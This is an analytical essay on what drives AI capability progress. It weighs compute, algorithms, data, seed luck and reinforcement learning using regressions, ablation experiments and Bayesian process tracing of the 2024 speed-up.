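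They estimated b at 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a model's score from, say, 30% to 49%. Dividing any other term by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute, measured in powers of ten. The period term for the last block is 0.69, and 10 to the power 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, so shared progress since the first block had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute. By the same conversion, Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times.

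Some of that efficiency may come from compute that the equation leaves out. Microsoft's Phi models were trained largely on text generated by bigger models, but the equation includes only the compute used to train the small model. The developer terms for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from those of small developers. The clearest evidence for secret sauce therefore comes from companies that made small models, not from those then thought to be leading the field.

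Mertens and colleagues then divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose compute alone explains 50% of the variance in scores, release date alone explains 40%, and the two together explain 60%. If compute enters the regression first, it gets 50 percentage points and the date adds 10. If the date enters first, it gets 40 and compute adds 20. The Shapley share is the average over all possible orders, here 35 points for compute and 25 for the date. The shares always add up to the total variance explained, and they don't depend on the order in which variables are entered. With three groups of variables, there are six possible orders.

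| Source of differences in score | Share of variance, all 809 models |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Shared progress over time | 7% |
| Peculiar to the model | 47% |

These percentages describe why models in the sample differ from one another, not why models improved. An algorithm that every laboratory adopted at once would explain none of the differences between models of the same date, however much it improved them all. Shared progress accounts for only 7% of the variance in this sample, yet it improved models as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. Compute has a large share partly because it varied so much, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every model had used the same amount, compute's share would have been zero, even though ten times more compute would still have helped just as much.

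A Shapley split can also divide an improvement instead of a variance, which is closer to a causal question. Ho and colleagues used it to divide the predicted gain from one model to another, and credited 60 to 95% of the gain to larger models and datasets. However, these shares depend on the averaging, which is a convention. In the earlier example, a laboratory moved from an LSTM to a Transformer and raised its budget 30-fold, for a combined gain of 780-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Shapley split credits 62% of that gain to the budget and 38% to the Transformer. Whatever share the Transformer gets, removing it would still reduce the gain 26-fold.

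### How much of the frontier is compute?

The study's claim most relevant to jumps is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This estimate comes from adding up the terms of the equation for the best model in the first and last periods. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

The change between these two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew about 5,000-fold.

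| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

(The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) On these figures, compute accounts for more than the whole gain. The last row is negative because GPT-4.5 used compute inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards.

The first row is b multiplied by the growth in compute (0.79 × 3.7 powers of ten), so any bias in b also biases that row. The calculation also assumes that one value of b fits all models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from major developers, b fell to 0.47. With that value, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5, or about 70%. It would still be the largest contributor, but it would no longer account for the whole total by itself. That sample has just 61 models, so these figures are imprecise.

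The growth in compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figure for GPT-4.5 and the study relies on a website's estimate. When Mertens and colleagues dropped all such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model. Going by the two models' scores, compute then accounts for 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8, so it is still the largest contributor.

The developer terms deal with only part of Whitfill's objection. They remove the bias that arises if some companies are always better and always use more compute, but not the bias that arises if a company finds a good method, sees it work on a small scale and only then pays for a huge training run. The remaining differences between models show how large this second bias could be. Within the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for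 the period. Some of that gap is probably due to models built for special purposes and to errors in the compute figures, but a method that treats every model of a given date as equally efficient clearly ignores large differences.

The study also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. In a check that included them, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The main analysis therefore provides little evidence about the speed-up of 2024, because it omits the models most often credited with it.

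### Threefold or sixtyfold?

Later estimates of efficiency gains are mostly higher than threefold. In a paper of December 2025 with Google DeepMind, Epoch AI tried to avoid confusing compute with algorithms by measuring the effect of compute only within families of models that share a training recipe. It used the equation

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, b rose by 0.297 a year among record-setting models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

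This answers Whitfill's objection well in principle, since quality barely varies within a family, but it makes the result depend on 12 models from one company. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. If compute helps less, as it seems to in the Llama 3.1 family, algorithms must account for more of the progress. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

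*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not use k. MIRI studies risks from advanced AI. The analyst picked a level of capability, found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. He repeated this for many levels. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, while an average using weights he chose for each level gave 60-fold.

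Trend lines fitted to only a few models can be extremely steep. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that one capability level in this analysis implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which at face value implies a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year. Such outliers affect an average much more than a median. Overall, the analyst expected a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

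| Method | Models compared | Yearly gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time in an equation for loss | Published models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Slope from Llama families | Record-setters in capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Slope from Llama families | Record-setters in recipe quality | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Median of lines | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× | None |
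| Weighted average of lines | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 60× | None |

Much of the spread comes from what each method measures. The first measures how well models predict text, while the others use benchmarks, on which extra training after the main run can raise scores a lot. The last two rows track catch-up, meaning how cheaply anyone can match an existing result. By distilling a larger model, a company can catch up cheaply without knowing how to build a better one. So a 60-fold yearly gain in catch-up is compatible with much slower gains at the frontier, and only frontier gains could explain a jump there. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

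Similar estimates can also mislead, because they may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, points out that three well-known figures of roughly 3- or 4-fold a year measure different things, and that one of them tracks the falling cost of running models rather than training them. It also argues that the trend found by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets. If laboratories had switched to it in 2018 and then changed only their budgets, the regression would still find a tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, or 39% a year. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM in the experiment described earlier supports the premise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress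 in AI* (2025), which reports that experiment, finds that measured gains also depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

The effect of data is even harder to isolate by regression. The essay's example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for about 1/600 of the training cost. Its author suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. These multiply to 600, but the product would be the same if algorithms contributed 10 and data 4. The total cost can't show which split is right, and neither can the regressions above, which leave out data quality.

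### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If AI begins to do AI research, a laboratory could in effect gain thousands of researchers without any more chips. Whether that would cause a jump depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute and researchers start out equally important. If σ is 2, 100 times as many researchers with the same compute would produce 30 times as much research effort. If σ is 0.5, they would produce less than twice as much, because most of them would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

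Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory minimises its costs, then

ln(K / H) = constant + σ·ln(w / r)

K is the compute a laboratory uses for research, H is its number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. As compute gets cheaper relative to people, a laboratory that can easily substitute one for the other will use much more compute per person. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, was 2.58 across 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

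Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version in which research needs experiments close to the size of the best current models, so experiments become more expensive as those models grow. This version adds the compute used to train the firm's main models as a variable, and it gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. Depending on the version, the same data suggest either that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips or that they would achieve nothing without them.

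The second result depends heavily on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they took it to be one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Research compute therefore adds no information once training compute is in the equation. σ can then be estimated only from whether firms had fewer staff when wages were high relative to the price of compute, and they hardly did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time.

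The first result is also less reliable than it looks. Compute became cheaper throughout the period while laboratories used more and more of it per person, so the 27 observations largely reflect one shared trend. Using local wages as an instrument barely changed the estimate, at 2.77, but calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, below the dividing line at 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study for the possibility that compute for experiments could hold back AI progress. The citation is fair, but it relies on one of the study's two results, and the other supports the opposite view.

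## Rerunning parts of AI history as experiments

A regression can only compare the models that laboratories chose to train, but AI researchers can also train new ones. The recipes and data behind many older models are public, so someone can train a 2019 model on 2025 data and see what difference the data makes. Social upheavals can't be tested this way, since nobody can rerun the French Revolution with a solvent treasury. In AI experiments, researchers also set the compute and the algorithm themselves, which avoids the problem Whitfill raises, that laboratories choose their budgets after seeing how good their methods are.

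Researchers call a rerun that removes or replaces one component an ablation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a performance target that every version of the model can reach, such as a certain loss.
2. Train the complete recipe at several budgets and record how much compute it needs to reach the target.
3. Replace one component with its predecessor, readjust the other settings to suit it, and train again.
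4. Divide the compute needed with the old component by the compute needed with the new one. If these are 8 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is four.
5. Replace several components together, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

The readjustment in step 3 is easy to neglect, and skipping it usually biases the comparison toward the newer method. For example, researchers long thought that an old training algorithm, SGD, was much worse for Transformers than its successor, Adam. They later found that SGD performs nearly as well if it processes very few examples at a time.

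### Gains that don't multiply

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supplied the earlier comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. They found these gains when they changed one component at a time:

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
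|---|---|
| Formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input | 1.17× |
| Way of marking the order of words | 1.44× |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main step, not after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| Schedule for slowing down learning during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplied together, these come to about 3.5. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all of them at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the "Retro" Transformer that resulted. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain is 7.9. (Another passage of the paper gives 16.7 and 6.3, which is nearly the same ratio.)

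The size of this overstatement is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.5, but both figures are still below the product.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Ford Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Suppose, in an invented example, that two new components work well only together:

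| Recipe | Compute needed to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Both components old | 2.2 |
| Either one new | 2.0 |
| Both new | 1.0 |

Removing either component from the new recipe doubles the compute needed, which suggests that the two together reduce compute by a factor of four. Adding either one to the old recipe reduces compute by a factor of only 1.1, which suggests a combined factor of 1.21. The actual combined factor is 2.2. An ablation therefore measures what a component contributes to a particular recipe, and a researcher who wants to know what it contributed when it was new should add it to the recipe of that time. Measuring every interaction requires training every combination, which takes 4 versions for two components and 32 for five.

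### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each budget:

loss = 1.9 + A / Cᵅ

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain:

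gain = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.39

Here C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4, so the gain grows from 7.9-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to about 30-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later changes seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

An improvement that gives the same proportional gain at every scale produces a level shift, while one that gives a larger gain at larger scales produces a slope change for as long as budgets keep rising. For example, if a laboratory quadruples its compute every year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.7-fold a year without any further invention.

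To estimate what algorithms contributed by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Besides the Transformer, they found one other change whose benefit grows with scale: a new rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Under the rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large and a dataset 1.9 times as large. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 recommended a more even split, with a model about 2.8 times as large and a dataset about 3.5 times as large, by the equation that Gundlach and colleagues use.

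| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share on a log scale | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% | Extrapolated from small runs |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% | Calculated from a published equation |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6× | 12% | Small runs and published estimates |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% | |

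The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, but nobody has measured that gain at this scale. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860, even with the curve fixed to match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, it would range from 17 to 2.2 million. The two changes account for most of the gain in all these variations, so their majority share is more trustworthy than the total.

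*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives different totals in different versions. The abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives 6,930. The latest version gives 6,930 in its abstract but 3,360 in its main text.

Both extrapolated totals are closer than the small-run results to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their regression. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the measured 7.9-fold gain, combined with published estimates for data and other changes, comes to only 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency by only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware. Given the doubts about the 22,000-fold figure, though, being closer to it only weakly supports the extrapolated totals.

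A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the Transformer's lead. Gundlach and colleagues found that published settings for one LSTM gave a loss of 6.5, while turning off a single feature lowered it to 5.9. They found little earlier work on how to tune LSTMs as they grow, whereas researchers have spent years learning to do this for Transformers. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even alter how it changes with scale.

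### Seven recipes and seven datasets

All these runs used the same collection of web text, so they couldn't show what better data contributes. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 experiment that varied both the model recipe and the data. The experimenters took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained every recipe on every dataset. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to keep the most useful text.

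Loss on a collection of text favours models trained on similar text, so the experimenters compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

They also checked whether some recipes depend on particular data, using all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a simple equation:

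score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

This explained 88% of the variance in scores. With 12 free values besides the average, it would explain only about 25% of the variance in purely random scores, so recipes and datasets do seem to contribute largely separately. However, the experimenters trained each combination only once, so the other 12% could come from interactions between recipes and datasets or from luck. Separating the two would require repeated runs.

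When converted into compute, the gains overlap more than the 88% figure implies. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but the 2025 recipe and dataset together improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying again overstates the combined gain, this time by about a factor of three. One possible reason is that the 2025 pair needs only a very small run to match the 2019 score, and the newer recipe may help less at that size.

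The crossed experiment credits mostly data and Gundlach and colleagues credit mostly the Transformer, in part because they cover different periods. The crossed experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. For the years since GPT-2, the two sets of results broadly agree that new recipes saved little compute in small runs, at 3.7-fold in one and 1.3- to 2.7-fold in the other. They mainly disagree about how much data contributed. Gundlach and colleagues took a rough threefold gain from other studies, and their own experiments couldn't have corrected it.

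The 12-fold gain for data also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and court opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters think this is because their benchmarks use ordinary web English. The two datasets might have ranked differently on benchmarks in programming or law.

### The same recipe with another seed

Two training runs with the same recipe can end differently, because each starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order. A seed is the number that determines these random choices.

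In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer sums and others did not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

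Anyone who trains only one model of each size can see a jump that is partly luck. Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next size up. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds. Even if both sizes succeed half the time, this happens in a quarter of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher would need about 95 runs of each size.

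The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain it. When they increased the number of layers, successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, well before most runs succeeded. A model may therefore need a certain minimum size to learn a skill at all, but an estimate of that minimum from a single run can easily be too high.

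Retraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead reset the final layers of two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to random values, using 80 different seeds. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25%. This is weaker evidence than full retraining because the runs of each model shared most of their starting parameters. Much of the difference in scores also came from whether the model had relearned the required answer format, rather than from its knowledge of the subjects tested.

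Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined complete training runs instead. They used the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from many points in training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. Ten successes out of ten don't show that success is certain, because a recipe that works only 74% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about once in every 20 sets of ten.

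Baherwani and colleagues then ran an experiment within a single training run. A Transformer's attention heads determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. The researchers took the copy of a model saved just before it learned a task and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next saved copy. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning which words to draw on had been the obstacle. The tasks were elementary, though, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

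This kind of luck weakens claims about a single skill more than claims about general progress. Zhao and colleagues found that overall training loss formed one smooth cluster across seeds even when MMLU results did not. An index such as the ECI also averages out some of the luck. If luck were independent across 40 equally weighted benchmarks, averaging would shrink it by a factor of about six. A sudden rise between two models on one benchmark is much weaker evidence of a jump than a similar rise in an index, especially if each laboratory trained only one model of each kind.

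### Do small runs speak for the frontier?

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might change with scale. A trend that is straight across small runs could bend at larger ones. Gains treated as constant could also grow. Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain increases with compute. The estimates differ too much to support a precise figure, but the studies make a constant gain doubtful.

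*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reported that, for models trained on images and captions, keeping only the best 10% of the data helped when compute was limited. This advantage shrank and then reversed as compute grew, because the models saw the same examples again and again.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found a similar reversal for language models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and compared it with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models with 15 million parameters stayed ahead when trained on any of the four less strictly filtered versions rather than the whole sample. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the whole sample eventually beat those trained on any of the filtered versions. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents whose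 words were in random order.

Mohri and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger samples and predicted that, for their full pool of 240 trillion tokens, one common data filter would stop being useful at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is some 10,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Forethought cites for today's training runs. If the prediction is right, this filter still helps at today's scale, though perhaps less than in small runs. The 12-fold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore a poor guide to the gain at the frontier.

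Small runs may be better at ranking datasets than at measuring how much they help. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared dataset rankings from small and large models in a project with over 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters, and rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower rates. A laboratory could therefore use small experiments to choose the better of two datasets and still not know whether the choice makes a twofold or tenfold difference.

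Small runs can also fail to show the benefit a new recipe was designed to provide. According to the paper on the crossed experiment, much research on models since 2019 has aimed to keep very large runs from breaking down. Runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP are unlikely to break down, so such work contributes almost nothing to the experiment's 3.7-fold gain. At the frontier, it could determine whether a training run is possible at all. If the old recipe can't reach the target with any amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

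### What about reinforcement learning?

These experiments concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They don't test the most popular explanation for the speed-up of 2024, which is reinforcement learning, a later stage that is part of post-training. Forethought knows of no study that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

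There is reason to expect reinforcement learning to have a larger effect after more pretraining, because a model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 100 attempts, its chance of earning any reward is about 1%. If pretraining raises its success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to about 63%. Reinforcement learning could then seem to start working suddenly even though pretraining had improved gradually, and both would be causes of the jump.

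To test this, a researcher could take base models of several sizes and generations, give each the same reinforcement learning, and compare them with copies given other training with the same compute. Forethought points out that the result would depend on many earlier choices about data and training, and that the main benefit of reinforcement learning may lie in tasks unlike those it rewarded, for which nobody has proposed a clear measure. Forethought still thinks the benefit probably depends strongly on scale, but admits that the evidence isn't conclusive.

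### When would someone have found the idea?

A rerun takes the list of inventions as given. It can show how well an LSTM would have performed with 2023 budgets, but not whether people would still have been using LSTMs in 2023 if the inventors of the Transformer had worked on something else.

Forethought argues that growing compute makes ideas like the Transformer easier to discover. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times less for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss an advantage that large. On this view, growing compute partly causes the inventions that are counted as algorithmic progress in a regression.

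Reruns can check part of this argument by measuring how large an idea's advantage would have looked at the compute budgets of its time. For the Transformer, the argument looks weak. Dividing the 7.9-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP by the 1.33-fold gain from later changes leaves about sixfold for the Retro version, so even a tiny experiment could have revealed a large advantage, though the inventors might have seen a smaller one because they lacked today's knowledge of how to tune a Transformer. The Chinchilla rule fits the argument better, because a researcher limited to small budgets could easily have overlooked it. By the equation that Gundlach and colleagues use, the rule saves only about a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but makes training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² and about 11 times as efficient at 3 × 10²³.

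Even a large and visible advantage doesn't determine when an idea is adopted. Someone has to think of the idea, get the chips to try it, and persuade a laboratory to use it. Retraining old models doesn't test any of these steps.

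## Tracing the causes of a single episode

Process tracing explains a single episode using the traces that decisions leave in papers, release dates and company records. These traces can show who decided to use an idea and when, which retraining an old model can't. The researcher lists rival explanations, works out what each implies should have happened along the way, and then looks for evidence of it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) calls this evidence "diagnostic" and teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story.

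Suppose someone claims that a new dataset caused a jump in capability at one laboratory. The claim is false if the files arrived after training ended. An earlier arrival supports it only weakly, because laboratories are always acquiring data. If someone noted at the time that scores jumped when the team added the dataset, that would be strong support. The lack of such a note would be only weak evidence against the claim, because teams don't write everything down.

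The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named such tests in 1997. They differ in how probable a clue is if the explanation is true and how probable it is if the rival is true. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The probabilities below are invented.

| Test | Probability of the clue if the explanation is true | If the rival is true | Ratio if the clue turns up | Ratio if it doesn't |
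|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing one adds little support. Finding smoking-gun evidence nearly confirms an explanation, but not finding it barely weakens the case. A straw-in-the-wind test provides weak evidence whether the explanation passes or fails, while a doubly decisive test provides strong evidence either way. The dataset's arrival date is a hoop test, and the note is a smoking gun.

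### Weighing clues against named rivals

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop them altogether, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They mention a published example of a smoking gun in which the clue had a probability of 20% under the explanation and 5% otherwise. That is a ratio of only four. They work directly with Bayes' rule:

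new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Their main advice is to compare an explanation with specific rivals, never just with the claim that it is false. If a murder suspect is innocent, the probability that police would find the suspect's glove at the scene depends on who the killer was. It is fairly high if the killer was a bitter ex-spouse trying to frame the suspect, but very low if the killer was a stranger.

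Fairfield and Charman apply this to a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave in because the president publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Officials told her that the government had considered abolishing it several times before but always dropped the idea because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony 1,000 times as probable under her explanation as under the rival explanation that Chile's party system encourages cooperation, since the party system had been the same in those earlier years. They judge it only twice as probable under her explanation as under another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005.

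Two of her informants, a finance official and the former president, also credited the president's challenge. Fairfield and Charman gave their statements a combined ratio of ten. Counting each separately at ten would have given 100, but the two men had probably discussed the matter and shared a view of it. The general rule is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

where H is an explanation and E₁ and E₂ are clues. The last term is the probability of the second clue for someone who already knows the first.

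Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that nobody has a procedure for turning an interview into a probability, and that their analysis of this one reform ran longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They add that when clues support different explanations, small changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

Zaks (2020) goes further in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluding that the method, as it then stood, introduced more bias than it corrected. One dispute is over the requirement that only one explanation can be true, even though causes often work together. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply by Fairfield, Charman and Andrew Bennett, defends the requirement by separating causes from hypotheses. Causes A and B can both be at work, but the hypotheses "only A", "only B" and "A together with B" exclude one another. This is correct, but the number of hypotheses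 grows quickly, and five possible causes already give 31.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can also turn thin evidence into near certainty. Three circumstantial clues, each with a ratio of five, give odds of 125 to 1. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett answers that researchers have to make such judgements anyway and that the Bayesian version makes them visible. That is the best argument for using numbers, and it holds even if nobody believes the final percentage.

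### When did the speed-up of 2024 begin?

A cause has to come before its effect, so a possible cause of the speed-up fails a hoop test if it came later. But the date of the speed-up is uncertain. Korenblit refitted METR's data, allowing for errors in the listed task lengths, and found a break in early 2024. The broken line fitted about as well as a straight one, though, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

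| Data and method | Estimated date of the break |
|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, Epoch AI | October 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, Korenblit | Early 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, refitted with random models left out | Late April 2024 (median) |

The last row comes from fitting a broken line to METR's record-setting models a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of them. The median date of the break is 2024.31, and half of the dates fall between 2024.14 and 2024.35, or from late February to early May. The 5th percentile is 2023.00 and the 95th is 2024.36. On these figures, the speed-up started at least four months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September (2024.70), which is too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

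This hoop test is less strict than it appears. Estimates made with a fifth of the data left out usually vary only about half as much as estimates from fresh samples would. Fitted lines that must meet at the break also tend to bend before a sudden step, which makes the estimated break too early. Epoch AI dates the break on the same benchmark to a month after o1-preview's release, so the choice of method can change whether the break falls before or after the release.

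The ECI date also has a weakness, because the earlier trend relies on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes as highly uncertain. The scores used here also predate the index's switch to a Bayesian model, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists for November 2026.

### Five suspects

Each of the leading explanations implies something different about the months around the break.

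| Explanation | What should have happened if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | A speed-up soon after laboratories adopted it, around 2022 |
| Reasoning models | Little unusual progress before September 2024, and a large gap between reasoning models and others built on the same base |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, before reasoning models | Faster progress by ordinary models in early 2024, mostly in mathematics and programming |
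| Better data | Large gains without much more compute, mostly in areas the new data cover |
| More computing power | Faster growth in compute, and gains on nearly every test |

Human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's answers, fits the timing of the break worst. OpenAI's InstructGPT used it in January 2022, more than two years before most estimates of the break. It remains a slim possibility because the 5th percentile for the break's date is 2023.00, and because laboratories may have used it much more heavily in 2024.

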